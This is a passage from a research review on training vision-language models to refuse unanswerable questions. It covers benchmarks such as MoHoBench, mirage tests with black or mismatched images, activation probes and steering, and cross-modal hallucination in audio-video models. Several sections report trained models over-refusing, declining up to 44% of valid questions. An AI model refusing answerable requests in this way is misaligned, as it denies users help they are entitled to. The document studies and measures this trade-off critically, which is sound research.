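### Deciding before answering

He and Chen suggest making the decision whether to answer a separate step. They tested this on VAD-R, their filtered set of questions about ordinary photographs. Eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models identified 94.9%. But both groups became less reliable on the answerable questions. The open models recognised only 77.2% of them as answerable, and the closed models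 only 68.4%.

He and Chen's training method, Rep2Act, makes the model begin each response with a token that means "answerable" or "unanswerable". The reasoning and the final response come after it. One part of the training requires the correct token to beat the other by a set margin γ:

loss = max(0, γ − [score of correct token − score of other token])

This loss is zero once the gap reaches γ. Another part of the training teaches the model to follow its decision in the rest of the response, since it could otherwise choose "unanswerable" and then answer anyway. A third part trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to make the same decision.

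The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL correctly chose whether to answer or decline on 59.3% of the 300 test questions before training and 88.7% afterwards. Half of the questions were unanswerable, so always answering or always declining would score 50%. The improvement is large, but the training and test questions were produced the same way and may share a style. On TUBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, the 3-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 53.3%, only 1.1 points above GPT-4o's.

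### Whether selective refusal amounts to self-awareness

Wang and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "intrinsic self-awareness". After training, their model refused more often on questions where the original model's sampled answers had been less accurate. This held for familiar kinds of question and for A-OKVQA. Song and colleagues similarly conclude that their model "genuinely recognizes its boundaries", citing the transfer to ScienceQA and the probabilities the model gives to refusals.

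Some evidence supports these claims. The refusals were more selective than chance on benchmarks that weren't part of the training, which a fixed habit of refusing could not produce. A model that could detect its own uncertainty would behave similarly.

Some kinds of question are difficult for almost every model. The year a pictured bridge opened is harder to give than the colour of a bus, and a model can tell the hard question from the easy one by its wording. It could therefore learn to decline questions about dates, rare species and engineers without using any information about its own knowledge. Its refusals would still correlate with its confidence before refusal training, and the habit could carry over to other benchmarks with similar questions.

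Researchers could test this by finding questions that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly and the 13-billion-parameter version doesn't, and the reverse. They could then train each model once on its own labels and once on the other model's, and check which questions it declines. If both sets of labels work equally well, the model has probably learned which questions are generally hard. If its own labels work better, the case for self-knowledge is stronger.

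Wang and colleagues also claim that this training helps a model use its knowledge more effectively, because its accuracy rises on the questions it still answers. But that accuracy can rise simply because the model declines questions it is more likely to get wrong. On MMMU, instruction tuning raised accuracy among answered questions from 34.7% to 50.2%, while the number of correct answers fell by more than half.

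*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that text-only models trained on example refusals have difficulty carrying the behaviour over to new domains. This could be because the models learn to refuse based on the type of question, and the clues that mark a hard question in one domain may be absent in another. Ahmed and colleagues designed their training to prevent this by changing only the image, so the wording cannot reveal when to refuse.

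## Whether trained refusals depend on the missing evidence

Most tests of refusal use questions written to be unanswerable, so a model may do well by recognising their wording without detecting what is missing from the picture.

### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MoHoBench*, collected 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 pictures. They divide them into four kinds, shown here with questions about one photograph of elephants on rocky ground:

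| Kind | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why are the elephants gathering near the water? |
| False premise | 2,623 | How do they keep warm in the snowy tundra? |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Does the scene suggest that all living beings are connected? |
| Vague | 2,430 | What colour is the thing behind them? |

The 28 models tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average. Size explained little of the variation. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters refused 55.3%, a Qwen model with 72 billion refused 7.4%, and a Phi model with 4.2 billion refused 30.0%. The Llama model also had the lowest scores for the reasons it gave and for general helpfulness.

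The average is low partly because Zhu and colleagues first put the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three tried to answer. They then included some of the same models in the test. Refusing also may not always be the best response, since a third of the questions are subjective and a clearly labelled opinion seems a reasonable reply to many of them. Because the benchmark has no answerable questions, a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

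If refusals depended on the available evidence, we might expect models to refuse more often when the pictures get worse. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 of the questions and five Llama and Qwen models. Two kinds of visual noise lowered the refusal rate in every model, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects, from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a noisy picture leaves enough visible for a model to answer as if it understood the scene.

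Another possibility is that noise hides the contradiction in a false premise, since a model has to see the rocky ground to notice that there is no snow. Results for each kind of question would help separate these explanations, but the published breakdown covers only the contrast experiment. In that experiment, the refusal rate for context-dependent questions rose from 30.4% to 33.4%, and the rates for the other three kinds changed by less than one percentage point.

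Training raised the refusal rate much more than any change to the pictures did. After supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL refused 98.9% of the questions, up from 28.9%. But the average score for its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Scores of 1 to 3 are reserved for refusals with no explanation, so many of the new refusals must have lacked one. DPO led to fewer refusals than supervised fine-tuning (83.0%), but with better reasons (6.2).

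### Refusals that also answer

Suresh and colleagues examined such refusals more closely. They took 900 MoHoBench questions about 176 pictures not used in training, and had a language model, Qwen3.5, sort the responses by their stated reason. A separate label marked mixed responses, which contain refusal language but also attempt an answer. An invented example is "The photograph does not show who owns the shop, but it is probably a local family."

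The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused when given no added instruction. SimPO, like ORPO, is a preference method that needs no frozen copy of the model.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3, 2 billion parameters | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
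| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

These rates overstate how often the models withheld an answer. Up to 31% of responses were mixed after supervised fine-tuning, and up to 33% after ORPO. For the smallest model after supervised fine-tuning, 789 of the 900 responses counted as refusals and 251 were mixed. A mixed response may or may not count as a refusal, so the number of clean refusals lies between 538 and 649, or 60% to 72% of the questions, compared with the 87.7% in the table.

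Suresh and colleagues found that nearly all refusals after supervised fine-tuning cited a lack of evidence, which seems to conflict with the poor reasons Zhu and colleagues found after similar training. The two studies used different judges, partly different models and different measures. A stock phrase about insufficient information would be enough for Suresh and colleagues' label, whereas a high score from Zhu and colleagues requires an explanation that fits the question and the picture. A model that has learned to repeat such a phrase could therefore do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

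### The same picture with a different instruction

Suresh and colleagues also tested the untrained models with three instructions. The first told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The second was more general and told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without mentioning images or evidence. The third concerned only harmful requests and told the model to answer benign ones normally, so it gave no reason to refuse these questions. The table shows the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, with the instruction placed before and after the question.

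| Instruction | InternVL3, 2 billion (before / after) | InternVL3, 8 billion (before / after) | Qwen2.5-VL (before / after) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | +27.0 / +19.4 | +38.9 / +30.8 | +30.3 / +45.2 |
| General | +41.4 / +33.1 | +30.9 / +18.4 | +21.6 / +27.3 |
| Safety | +13.2 / +10.3 | +6.3 / +0.2 | −1.6 / −2.3 |

The pictures and questions were the same throughout, so the evidence cannot explain these differences. It is reasonable for an instruction to make a model more cautious, but its position should not matter much. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL. For the smallest model, the general instruction had a larger effect than the one that described the actual problem.

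The totals hide further changes. When the safety instruction came before the question, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points. But it switched from answering to refusing on 6.3% of all 900 questions, and from refusing to answering on 7.9%. Across all three models and instructions, moving an instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of questions. (Suresh and colleagues also raised refusal rates by altering the models' internal activations.)

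The check for false refusals was to ask each trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 pictures, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU, the test of college-level subjects, changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, which is within sampling error. So the models had not learned to refuse everything. But a request to describe a picture looks nothing like the unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse questions in their style would also pass. A harder control would be to ask a question in the same style about a visible detail, such as what colour the elephant on the left is.

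### One question with four pictures

Ahmed and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by pairing each training question with four images: the original image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and one from a different domain. The last three are the kinds used in their mirage tests. The target response is the correct answer for the original image and a refusal for the other three. They used 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames, which gave 12,000 training examples.

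The loss is the average over the four cases:

loss = −¼ × [ log P(answer | question, own image) + log P(refusal | question, black image) + log P(refusal | question, same-domain image) + log P(refusal | question, other-domain image) ]

This penalizes a model for ignoring the image, even if the question gives away the answer. Suppose the text always reveals the correct answer and all refusals use the same sentence. A model that ignores the image does best by refusing with 75% probability, which gives an average loss of 0.81 bits, while a model that checks the image can reduce its loss to zero. With ordinary training data, the model that ignores the image would also reach zero loss by using the same text.

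Ahmed and colleagues' full method has a matching stage before this refusal stage. The matching stage uses no answers and trains only the connector. For each question, it trains the connector to make its output for the correct image more similar to the question than its outputs for four other candidate images. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, but with one question and five images instead of one picture and a batch of captions. The refusal stage then freezes the connector and trains a small set of added weights in the language model.

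The main measure is the mirage rate for black and wrong images, which GPT-5.5 judges using image captions. To validate the judge, two people labelled 420 responses and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.5's agreement with the final labels was moderate, with a kappa of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The text-only judge that Asadi and colleagues introduced reached 0.47.

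Both judges overcount mirages, but the human labels also show a large improvement. In one training run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the mirage rate based on human labels fell from 39.4% before training to 11.8% after both stages. Based on the main judge's labels, it fell from 44.8% to 13.9%.

### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues then retrained this Qwen model with different sets of examples, using only the refusal stage, and tested each version on 500 further questions. All figures are percentages. The last two columns cover questions shown with their own image.

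| Training examples | Mirages, all black and wrong images | Black | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | Declined, own image | Correct, own image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Answered questions only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Answered + black | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Answered + same-domain | 30.9 | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 53.8 |
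| Answered + other-domain | 41.1 | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 58.2 |
| Answered + both wrong kinds | 12.8 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 | 47.2 |
| All four cases | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 51.8 |
| Answered + generic refusals | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.8 |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9 | 82.2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 1.4 | 54.0 |

Training on answered questions alone more than doubled the mirage rate, even though each question came with the correct image. Part of the increase may come from the format of the answers, since half were no more than three tokens long and telling the untrained model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to about 90%. Whatever the cause, training on ordinary examples can remove a model's tendency to question a missing image.

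The most important control, the generic refusals, used the same kind of refusal sentence in response to unanswerable questions about valid images. After this training, the mirage rate was 77.3%, which was lower than after training on answers alone but still far higher than before any training. The refusals therefore carried over only a little to missing or wrong images. LRV-Instruction, the older dataset with questions about absent objects, gave a similar result. Learning to refuse based on the question did not teach the model to refuse when the image was missing or wrong.

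With all four cases, the model answered 77.8% of questions when it had the right image. When it had another image from the same domain, it produced mirages for 17.0% of the same questions. The questions were worded identically, so the difference must come from the image. Neither MoHoBench nor Suresh and colleagues' test can show this kind of dependence on evidence.

The model's behaviour still depended on the training examples. After training with black images, it never produced a mirage for a black image but produced one for 91.6% of wrong images, so it had learned to recognise black images rather than missing evidence. Training on both kinds of wrong image generalised better, reducing the mirage rate for black images from 72.4% to 21.8%.

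The exact choice of wrong images mattered less. Replacing the same-domain and other-domain images with two random ones gave a mirage rate of 5.8%. Using one refusal sentence for every case gave 5.5%. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the main comparison with two more training runs. The mirage rate stayed between 4.2% and 12.5% with all four cases and between 77.3% and 80.7% with generic refusals.

### Matching images to questions was not enough

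The matching stage trains the connector to tell right images from wrong ones. This might reduce mirages if their main cause is that standard training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image, the idea behind Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition. Used alone, the stage raised Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, according to the main judge. The human labels instead show a small fall, from 39.4% to 34.8%, so the increase may be an error by the judge, but most of the mirages remained on either measure.

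This does not disprove the proposition. The matching stage changes how the connector represents images but does not require the language model to use those representations in its answers. It also differs from the contrast in Ahmed and colleagues' theorem, which compares how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer. They trained with that contrast only in a preliminary study, where the mirage rate also stayed close to its original level. Both results fit their second proposition better, because neither contrast trains the model on what to write when the image is missing.

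The matching stage seems to add little even as preparation for refusal training. On the 500 development questions, Qwen2.5-VL had a mirage rate of 6.0% after both stages and 6.1% after the refusal stage alone, but it declined more valid questions after both (29.2% compared with 22.2%). Putting the matching stage last was worse. It undid the refusals for wrong images but not for black ones, and the mirage rate on the final test was between 50.9% and 57.6%.

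### The cost in declined questions

The final test used 1,000 questions that shared no images or question text with the training set. Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds, for 15 training runs. The models' mirage rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Earlier work on the method had involved 712 of these questions or their images, but the rates also fell in every run on the other 288, to between 2.0% and 12.0%.

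Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate, averaged over four runs, fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for wrong images from another domain. It fell less for wrong images from the same domain, from 37.5% to 24.4%. Telling a patient's X-ray from someone else's requires more than recognising the type of image, and in some cases the question may not contain enough information to distinguish them.

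The same model declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions, depending on the random seed. Ahmed and colleagues count all of these as false refusals, including refusals of questions the model would have got wrong, so the rate would be lower under the narrower definition. Accuracy was between 45.7% and 52.6%, compared with 47.0% before training. The trade-off was worse in one InternVL3 run, where the mirage rate was 2.9% but the model declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

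Much of the variation between runs seems to come from how readily the model refuses, not from how well it tells the images apart. The Qwen runs with the fewest mirages also had the most false refusals. After training, Ahmed and colleagues made the models refuse less often by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this cut false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. The mirage rates of two runs had differed by 8.1 points, but they differed by at most 2.7 when the runs had equal rates of false refusal.

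A developer can get some of the same benefit without retraining the model by using SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, to reject inputs when the image doesn't seem to fit the question. With SigLIP, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL had a mirage rate of 6.0% and a false refusal rate of 25.8%, about as good as the trained model. The trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly, at 45.4% compared with 38.4%, but the untrained model alone answered 55.2% correctly. Training had a clearer advantage in other models. At matched false refusal rates, it produced fewer mirages than SigLIP in nine of the 13 comparable runs and more in one.

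SigLIP's success suggests that a rough check of whether an image fits the question is enough to catch most of these cases. The trained model may do something similar, without checking whether the detail needed to answer is visible. Gurram's scans, edited to remove only the lesion, would be a stricter test.

One result does suggest that refusals depend more finely on the image. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, which they had not done in training, the model with only the refusal stage went from declining 22.2% of questions to 74.8%.

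### New domains, direct answers and valid images

The refusals carried over to unfamiliar kinds of image. For each of the ten domains, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the refusal stage without that domain, using three seeds. The mirage rate in the omitted domain was below the untrained model's in all 30 cases and averaged 9.0%, almost the same as the 8.5% for a model trained on all ten domains with both stages. Chest X-rays remained the hardest domain.

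They also tested the fully trained Qwen model on MMStar, an established benchmark that they had not used in training. The mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy with the correct images barely changed (56.3% before and 56.7% after). This is better evidence of transfer than the main test, which used the same procedure as the training data to choose wrong images. Still, black and wrong images are the kinds of input the model had learned to refuse.

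Demanding a direct answer doubled the untrained model's mirage rate but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. Suresh and colleagues' models became more likely to refuse when an instruction invited them to, so it would be useful to know whether training on different images also makes refusals less sensitive to such instructions.

The training did not make the model more reliable about images it did receive. On HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and misleading expectations, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% afterwards, a difference well within sampling error. None of the other trained versions improved on the original either. The refusal examples showed the model how to respond when an image did not fit the question, but for valid images it still learned from ordinary questions and answers.

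## What refusal training changes inside the model

Before refusal training, a model may already have an internal signal that something is wrong with a black image, even if that signal doesn't affect its answers. Training would then mainly need to connect the signal to a refusal. Without such a signal, training would have to create one or make the model more likely to refuse every question. Researchers examine the model's activations because its outputs alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

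### Signs of unanswerable questions before training

A simple probe for answerability compares averages. He and Chen take the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and calculate:

direction = average vector for answerable questions − average vector for unanswerable questions

score = (position along the direction − midpoint) / σ

The midpoint lies halfway between the two averages, and σ is the standard deviation of the positions in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answerable questions average 4 along this direction, unanswerable ones average 2, and σ is 1. A new question at 3.8 gets a score of 0.8, so the probe classifies it as answerable. He and Chen repeat the calculation at every layer, because a property may be readable in only some layers.

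A probe can also use the model's output scores. Before writing the first word of an answer, LLaVA computes a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The first word is often something like "the", which reveals little, but the full set of scores contains much more information. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on these scores for seven vision-language models. One task was to identify the unanswerable questions in VizWiz.

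The probe's detection score for the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 was between 89.9% and 91.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The score barely changed whether the prompt contained only the original question, added a hint that the question might be unanswerable, or asked directly whether it was. A detection score based only on the tokens that express the model's reply, such as "No", ranged from 60.9% to 80.1%. The scores for later words in the answer were less informative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more confident as it builds on what it has already written.

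The probe had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the model, it was trained on 20,523 labelled VizWiz examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned LLaVA on the probes' training data. Its answers improved but still did worse than the probe.

It is less clear what the probe detects. A classifier that used only CLIP's vectors for the image and the question also did well, although CLIP doesn't generate answers. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the datasets. Many VizWiz photographs are blurred or badly framed, so a probe could do well by detecting poor photographs. That is useful, but it would not help with a sharp photograph of the wader when the question is about what stood behind the photographer.

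A model's dependence on the image is a poor substitute for such a probe. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) removed visual evidence from the inputs of InstructBLIP, one of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and measured how the model reacted. The size of the reaction separated answerable from unanswerable questions at near chance. A model can rely heavily on a picture that lacks the detail the question requires, for example by using a shop's sign to guess who owns the shop.

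### Missing from the picture or missing from the model

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations also reflect why it can't answer. They collected 2,000 questions that LLaVA-1.5 almost never answered correctly. Some were beyond the extrinsic boundary, because the image lacked the necessary information, and others were beyond the intrinsic boundary, because the model lacked the perception or knowledge. They trained a small classifier to use the final-layer vector for the first token of the response to predict which kind of question it was, then tested it on another 200 questions.

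They describe the accuracy as high, though the paper doesn't give a number. If the result holds, it has a practical use, because a user whose question lies beyond the extrinsic boundary needs another photograph, while one whose question lies beyond the intrinsic boundary may need a web search or a better model. The refusals in Wang and colleagues' training data, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", don't distinguish between the two cases.

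The two kinds of question also came from different sources. Those beyond the intrinsic boundary came from existing datasets, while Wang and colleagues produced the others by asking GPT-4o to write questions that couldn't be answered from the image or by pairing existing questions with the wrong images. GPT-4o's questions may have a recognisable style, and a mismatched pair is easy to spot without self-knowledge. He and Chen's text-only classifier showed how informative such cues can be. Wang and colleagues would need the same control here, along with a test set in which both kinds of question were produced by the same procedure.

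### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

Even a probe that detects answerability itself doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is a separately trained program and can pick up a property that has no influence on what the model writes. For example, Chandhok and colleagues' probe identified bird species from LLaVA's image vectors far more accurately than LLaVA could name them. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the response changes.

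In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested text-only models on questions that are impossible to answer under the rules of mathematics or programming. Models often answer anyway, for example by giving 0 as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Each impossible question has an answerable counterpart, so the subject matter gives fewer cues about whether a question can be answered.

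Their probe first removes the 100 directions along which the activations for answerable questions vary most, which mainly reflect things like topic and format. It then finds the direction between the two averages in what remains. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe's average detection score was 93.9%. The signal was already present in models with only pretraining, where the probe averaged about 98% on the mathematical questions. The same approach scored only 61% at separating hard questions from easy ones, which suggests that the probe wasn't just detecting difficulty.

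Du and Hu then compared this recognition direction with the one associated with safety refusals, which they calculated from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. A third direction separated impossible questions that a model flagged as invalid from those it answered. Its similarity to the recognition direction was 0.40, which suggests that recognition only partly influenced the response. Du and Hu conclude that the models detect the impossibility but fail to use this information to refuse. He and Chen's behavioural results with images are consistent with this conclusion, since their models identified most unanswerable questions when asked to judge them but usually answered when given the questions alone.

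To test whether the recognition direction can affect behaviour, Du and Hu added it to the activations while the model was writing. In Mistral-7B, this made the model treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. When the model had flagged a question as impossible, subtracting the recognition direction removed the warning 38 to 44 points more often than subtracting a random one. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention. On programming questions, 2.1% of the originally normal responses changed at the two lowest strengths, 12.5% at the next and 35.4% at the highest.

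Results were less consistent in the other three models. In Qwen3-14B, the intervention worked on programming questions but failed in both directions on mathematics, partly because strong interventions produced garbled text. Language models helped label the responses, and people did not check every label.

Du and Hu's closest comparison to missing visual evidence uses questions whose answer is absent from a supplied passage, much as a detail can be absent from a photograph. Adding the recognition direction changed responses to the answerable versions by only 4 to 24 points more than adding a random direction did. The reverse test could not be measured because the models almost never said that the passage lacked the answer. The evidence that models already have the needed signal, and only have to connect it better to their responses, is therefore strongest for questions that break a formal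 rule and weakest for those most like questions about a picture.

### Pushing activations towards refusal

Suresh and colleagues carried out an intervention of this kind on vision-language models. They took unanswerable questions from MoHoBench and sorted them by whether the untrained model naturally refused or answered. They then calculated:

direction = average vector for refused questions − average vector for answered questions

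The vectors came from one layer at the last input token, and the two groups had the same mix of question types. During the test, Suresh and colleagues added the direction at that token and at each token the model generated. They chose the layer and strength using separate validation questions and kept both the same across instructions.

They compared the result with two controls, a random direction of the same length and a direction calculated after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each question type. The table shows the change in the refusal rate in percentage points, first with no added instruction and then with the instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence. The changes for the controls are calculated from the published differences.

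| Model | Refusal direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3, 2 billion parameters | +8.0 / +8.3 | −0.1 / −3.6 | −1.6 / −1.9 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | +4.4 / +3.9 | −2.0 / −1.9 | −0.5 / −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | +5.2 / +9.7 | −0.8 / −1.9 | 0.0 / −0.7 |

The refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 1.1 to 15.1 points across all three models and seven instruction conditions, and the increase was statistically clear in 20 of the 21 cases. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. The controls make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect, although Suresh and colleagues tried only one direction of each control type per model.

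This shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not what it represents. It was calculated only from unanswerable questions, so it separates those the model refuses from those it wrongly answers. Part of that difference could be recognition of missing evidence, and part could be a general readiness to decline. Depending on the model and condition, 43% to 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence. The intervention also had the opposite effect on 2.0% to 4.9% of all questions, turning refusals into answers. Suresh and colleagues accept that the direction is not a universal representation of visual uncertainty.

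The experiment also covered only models without refusal training. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the smallest model's refusal rate by about 74 points, far more than the intervention did, but the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning worked through the same direction. A follow-up could measure how far training moves the activations for answerable and unanswerable questions along that direction. If both moved equally, training would have increased the model's overall readiness to refuse. If only the activations for unanswerable questions moved, training would have made the response depend more on the evidence. Removing the direction from a trained model would then show whether its refusals rely on it.

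### Visual-Idk before and after training

Song and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 before and after refusal training. They forced the model to produce the sentence "I don't know." in response to known and unknown questions and recorded the average log probability of its tokens. A value closer to zero means the model assigned the sentence a higher probability.

| Questions | Before training | After ORPO | Change |
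| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 | +0.17 |
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 | +0.12 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.13 | +0.05 |

Song and colleagues say that this gap "proves" that the model has internalised the limits of its knowledge, but there was already a gap before training. Refusal also became more likely for both kinds of question. The increase for known questions, where a refusal would usually be a mistake, was about 70% as large as the increase for unknown ones. Most of the change therefore looks like a general increase in refusal, with a smaller part specific to unknown questions.

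The gap is somewhat larger than it looks, because the table gives averages per token. If the sentence contains six tokens, the difference of 0.08 typically makes the whole sentence about 1.6 times as likely for an unknown question as for a known one, and the difference of 0.13 makes it about 2.2 times as likely. But the paper gives no margin of error, so it is hard to know how much of the increase would recur in another training run.

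Song and colleagues also report that perplexity fell from 2.22 to 1.89 for unknown questions and from 2.42 to 2.14 for known ones. This isn't additional evidence, because perplexity is the same measurement in another form:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability)

For unknown questions after training, for example, exp(0.63) is about 1.88, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

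A more informative test would pair random unknown questions with random known ones and measure how often the refusal is more probable for the unknown question. If training raised the refusal's log probability by the same amount on every question, the result would not change. If the result improved on new kinds of question, training would have made the model better at separating unknown questions from known ones. Even then, the model might only be detecting questions that are hard for any model.

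### Whether training makes the difference easier to read

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaVA on examples from their tasks, which included unanswerable questions, harmful requests and false premises, improved its responses but usually made a probe on its first-token scores less accurate. The same happened when they mixed these examples into LLaVA's original training data and trained it again. If refusal training sharpened a model's recognition of what it can't answer, we might expect the probe to become more accurate.

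The result shows that refusals can improve without a clearer signal at the output. The model may still have the information. Training may have moved it to a layer that this probe doesn't read, or concentrated the output scores on a few stock openings and erased finer differences.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) tests a different kind of training, which builds the effect of activation steering into the model's weights. In a text-only model, this training made the boundary between the activations for known and unknown questions much clearer. It also reduced the hallucination rate on unknown questions by 42.9% without changing accuracy on known ones. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL this way on questions about pictures of food lowered its hallucination rate by 38.74% while preserving accuracy on questions it already knew.

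CASAL is designed to sharpen this boundary, so the separation shows that the method worked as intended. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO may not have the same effect, because they adjust only the probability of text. The clearer activations also come from the text-only model, so the Qwen2.5-VL result is evidence that behaviour improved, but not that the same internal change occurred.

### Errors that resemble knowledge

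Some wrong answers may be hard to refuse because the model produces them in much the same way as correct ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests this by having text-only models complete sentences. For an obscure person, a model may name a birthplace that has little connection to anything it has learned about that person. For Barack Obama, it may name Chicago, which is associated with him but is not his birthplace.

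To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model was relying on what it had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. In the Llama model, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

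A probe on the model's final activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a detection score of 93%, compared with only 69% for associated errors. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers is built in, because the sorting method selects errors that depend strongly on the subject. But the researchers found the same pattern when they corrupted the subject's activations at different layers, a test that was not part of the sorting.

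They then trained the Llama model to refuse 1,000 errors of one type and to keep its original responses to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of correct answers, so the training gave it no ability to separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33%.

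Associated errors, the difficult type, made up only 16% of all errors but were more common for well-known subjects. They rose from 1% of responses about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia to 14% for the most-viewed, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. A refusal benchmark full of obscure subjects could therefore make refusal training look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

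The same division may apply to errors about pictures. If a model has no idea what species a bird is and picks a name at random, the error should resemble an unassociated one. Saying that a five-legged dog has four legs, or that the rare wader is a dunlin, should resemble an associated error. Refusal training would then help more with the random name than with the other two errors. Fixing those would require better perception or a check against an outside source.

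A multimodal version of the experiment could sort errors by blocking the model's attention to the image vectors for the subject instead of to its name. The researchers would also have to record whether the model identified the subject correctly. The answer "Dunlin" could come from confidently misidentifying the bird, while a wrong wintering ground could come from identifying the bird correctly but recalling the wrong fact. Training on one kind of error may not carry over to the other. Visual-Idk labels both kinds "unknown", so its results can't show whether the roughly one in three unknown questions that the ORPO-trained model refused were mostly of the easier kind.

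## The same problem in sound and video

Models that take both sound and video can make an error that image models cannot. They can use one input to fill in content that is missing from the other, which researchers call a cross-modal hallucination. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clip that shows a man standing in front of a boat. The model's description mentioned his voice and the "occasional splash of a fish jumping out of the water", although the recording contained neither sound. Similarly, the sound of thunder can lead a model to report lightning that no frame shows.

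An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, and the language model receives them along with the vectors from the video's frames. As with images, the design doesn't require the answer to depend on the relevant input, so a visible boat can make the word "splash" more likely even if the recording contains no splash.

The model may report a splash because it detected that there was none but the picture overrode this, or because it processes audio poorly and uses the picture to fill the gap. Removing the picture should correct the answer in the first case but not in the second.

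### Early tests of each input

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, collected 1,200 clips and asked two yes-or-no questions about each, one about something present and one about something absent. To test whether seeing an object makes a model report its sound, they chose clips showing a silent object, such as an unused hammer, and asked whether the model heard it. To test the reverse, they asked whether the model saw things that could be heard but not seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the six models that took both video and audio.

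| Model | Sound present | Sound absent | Object present | Object absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.5 | 34.0 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Reka Core | 35.6 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| GroundingGPT | 99.5 | 1.0 | 98.5 | 23.5 |

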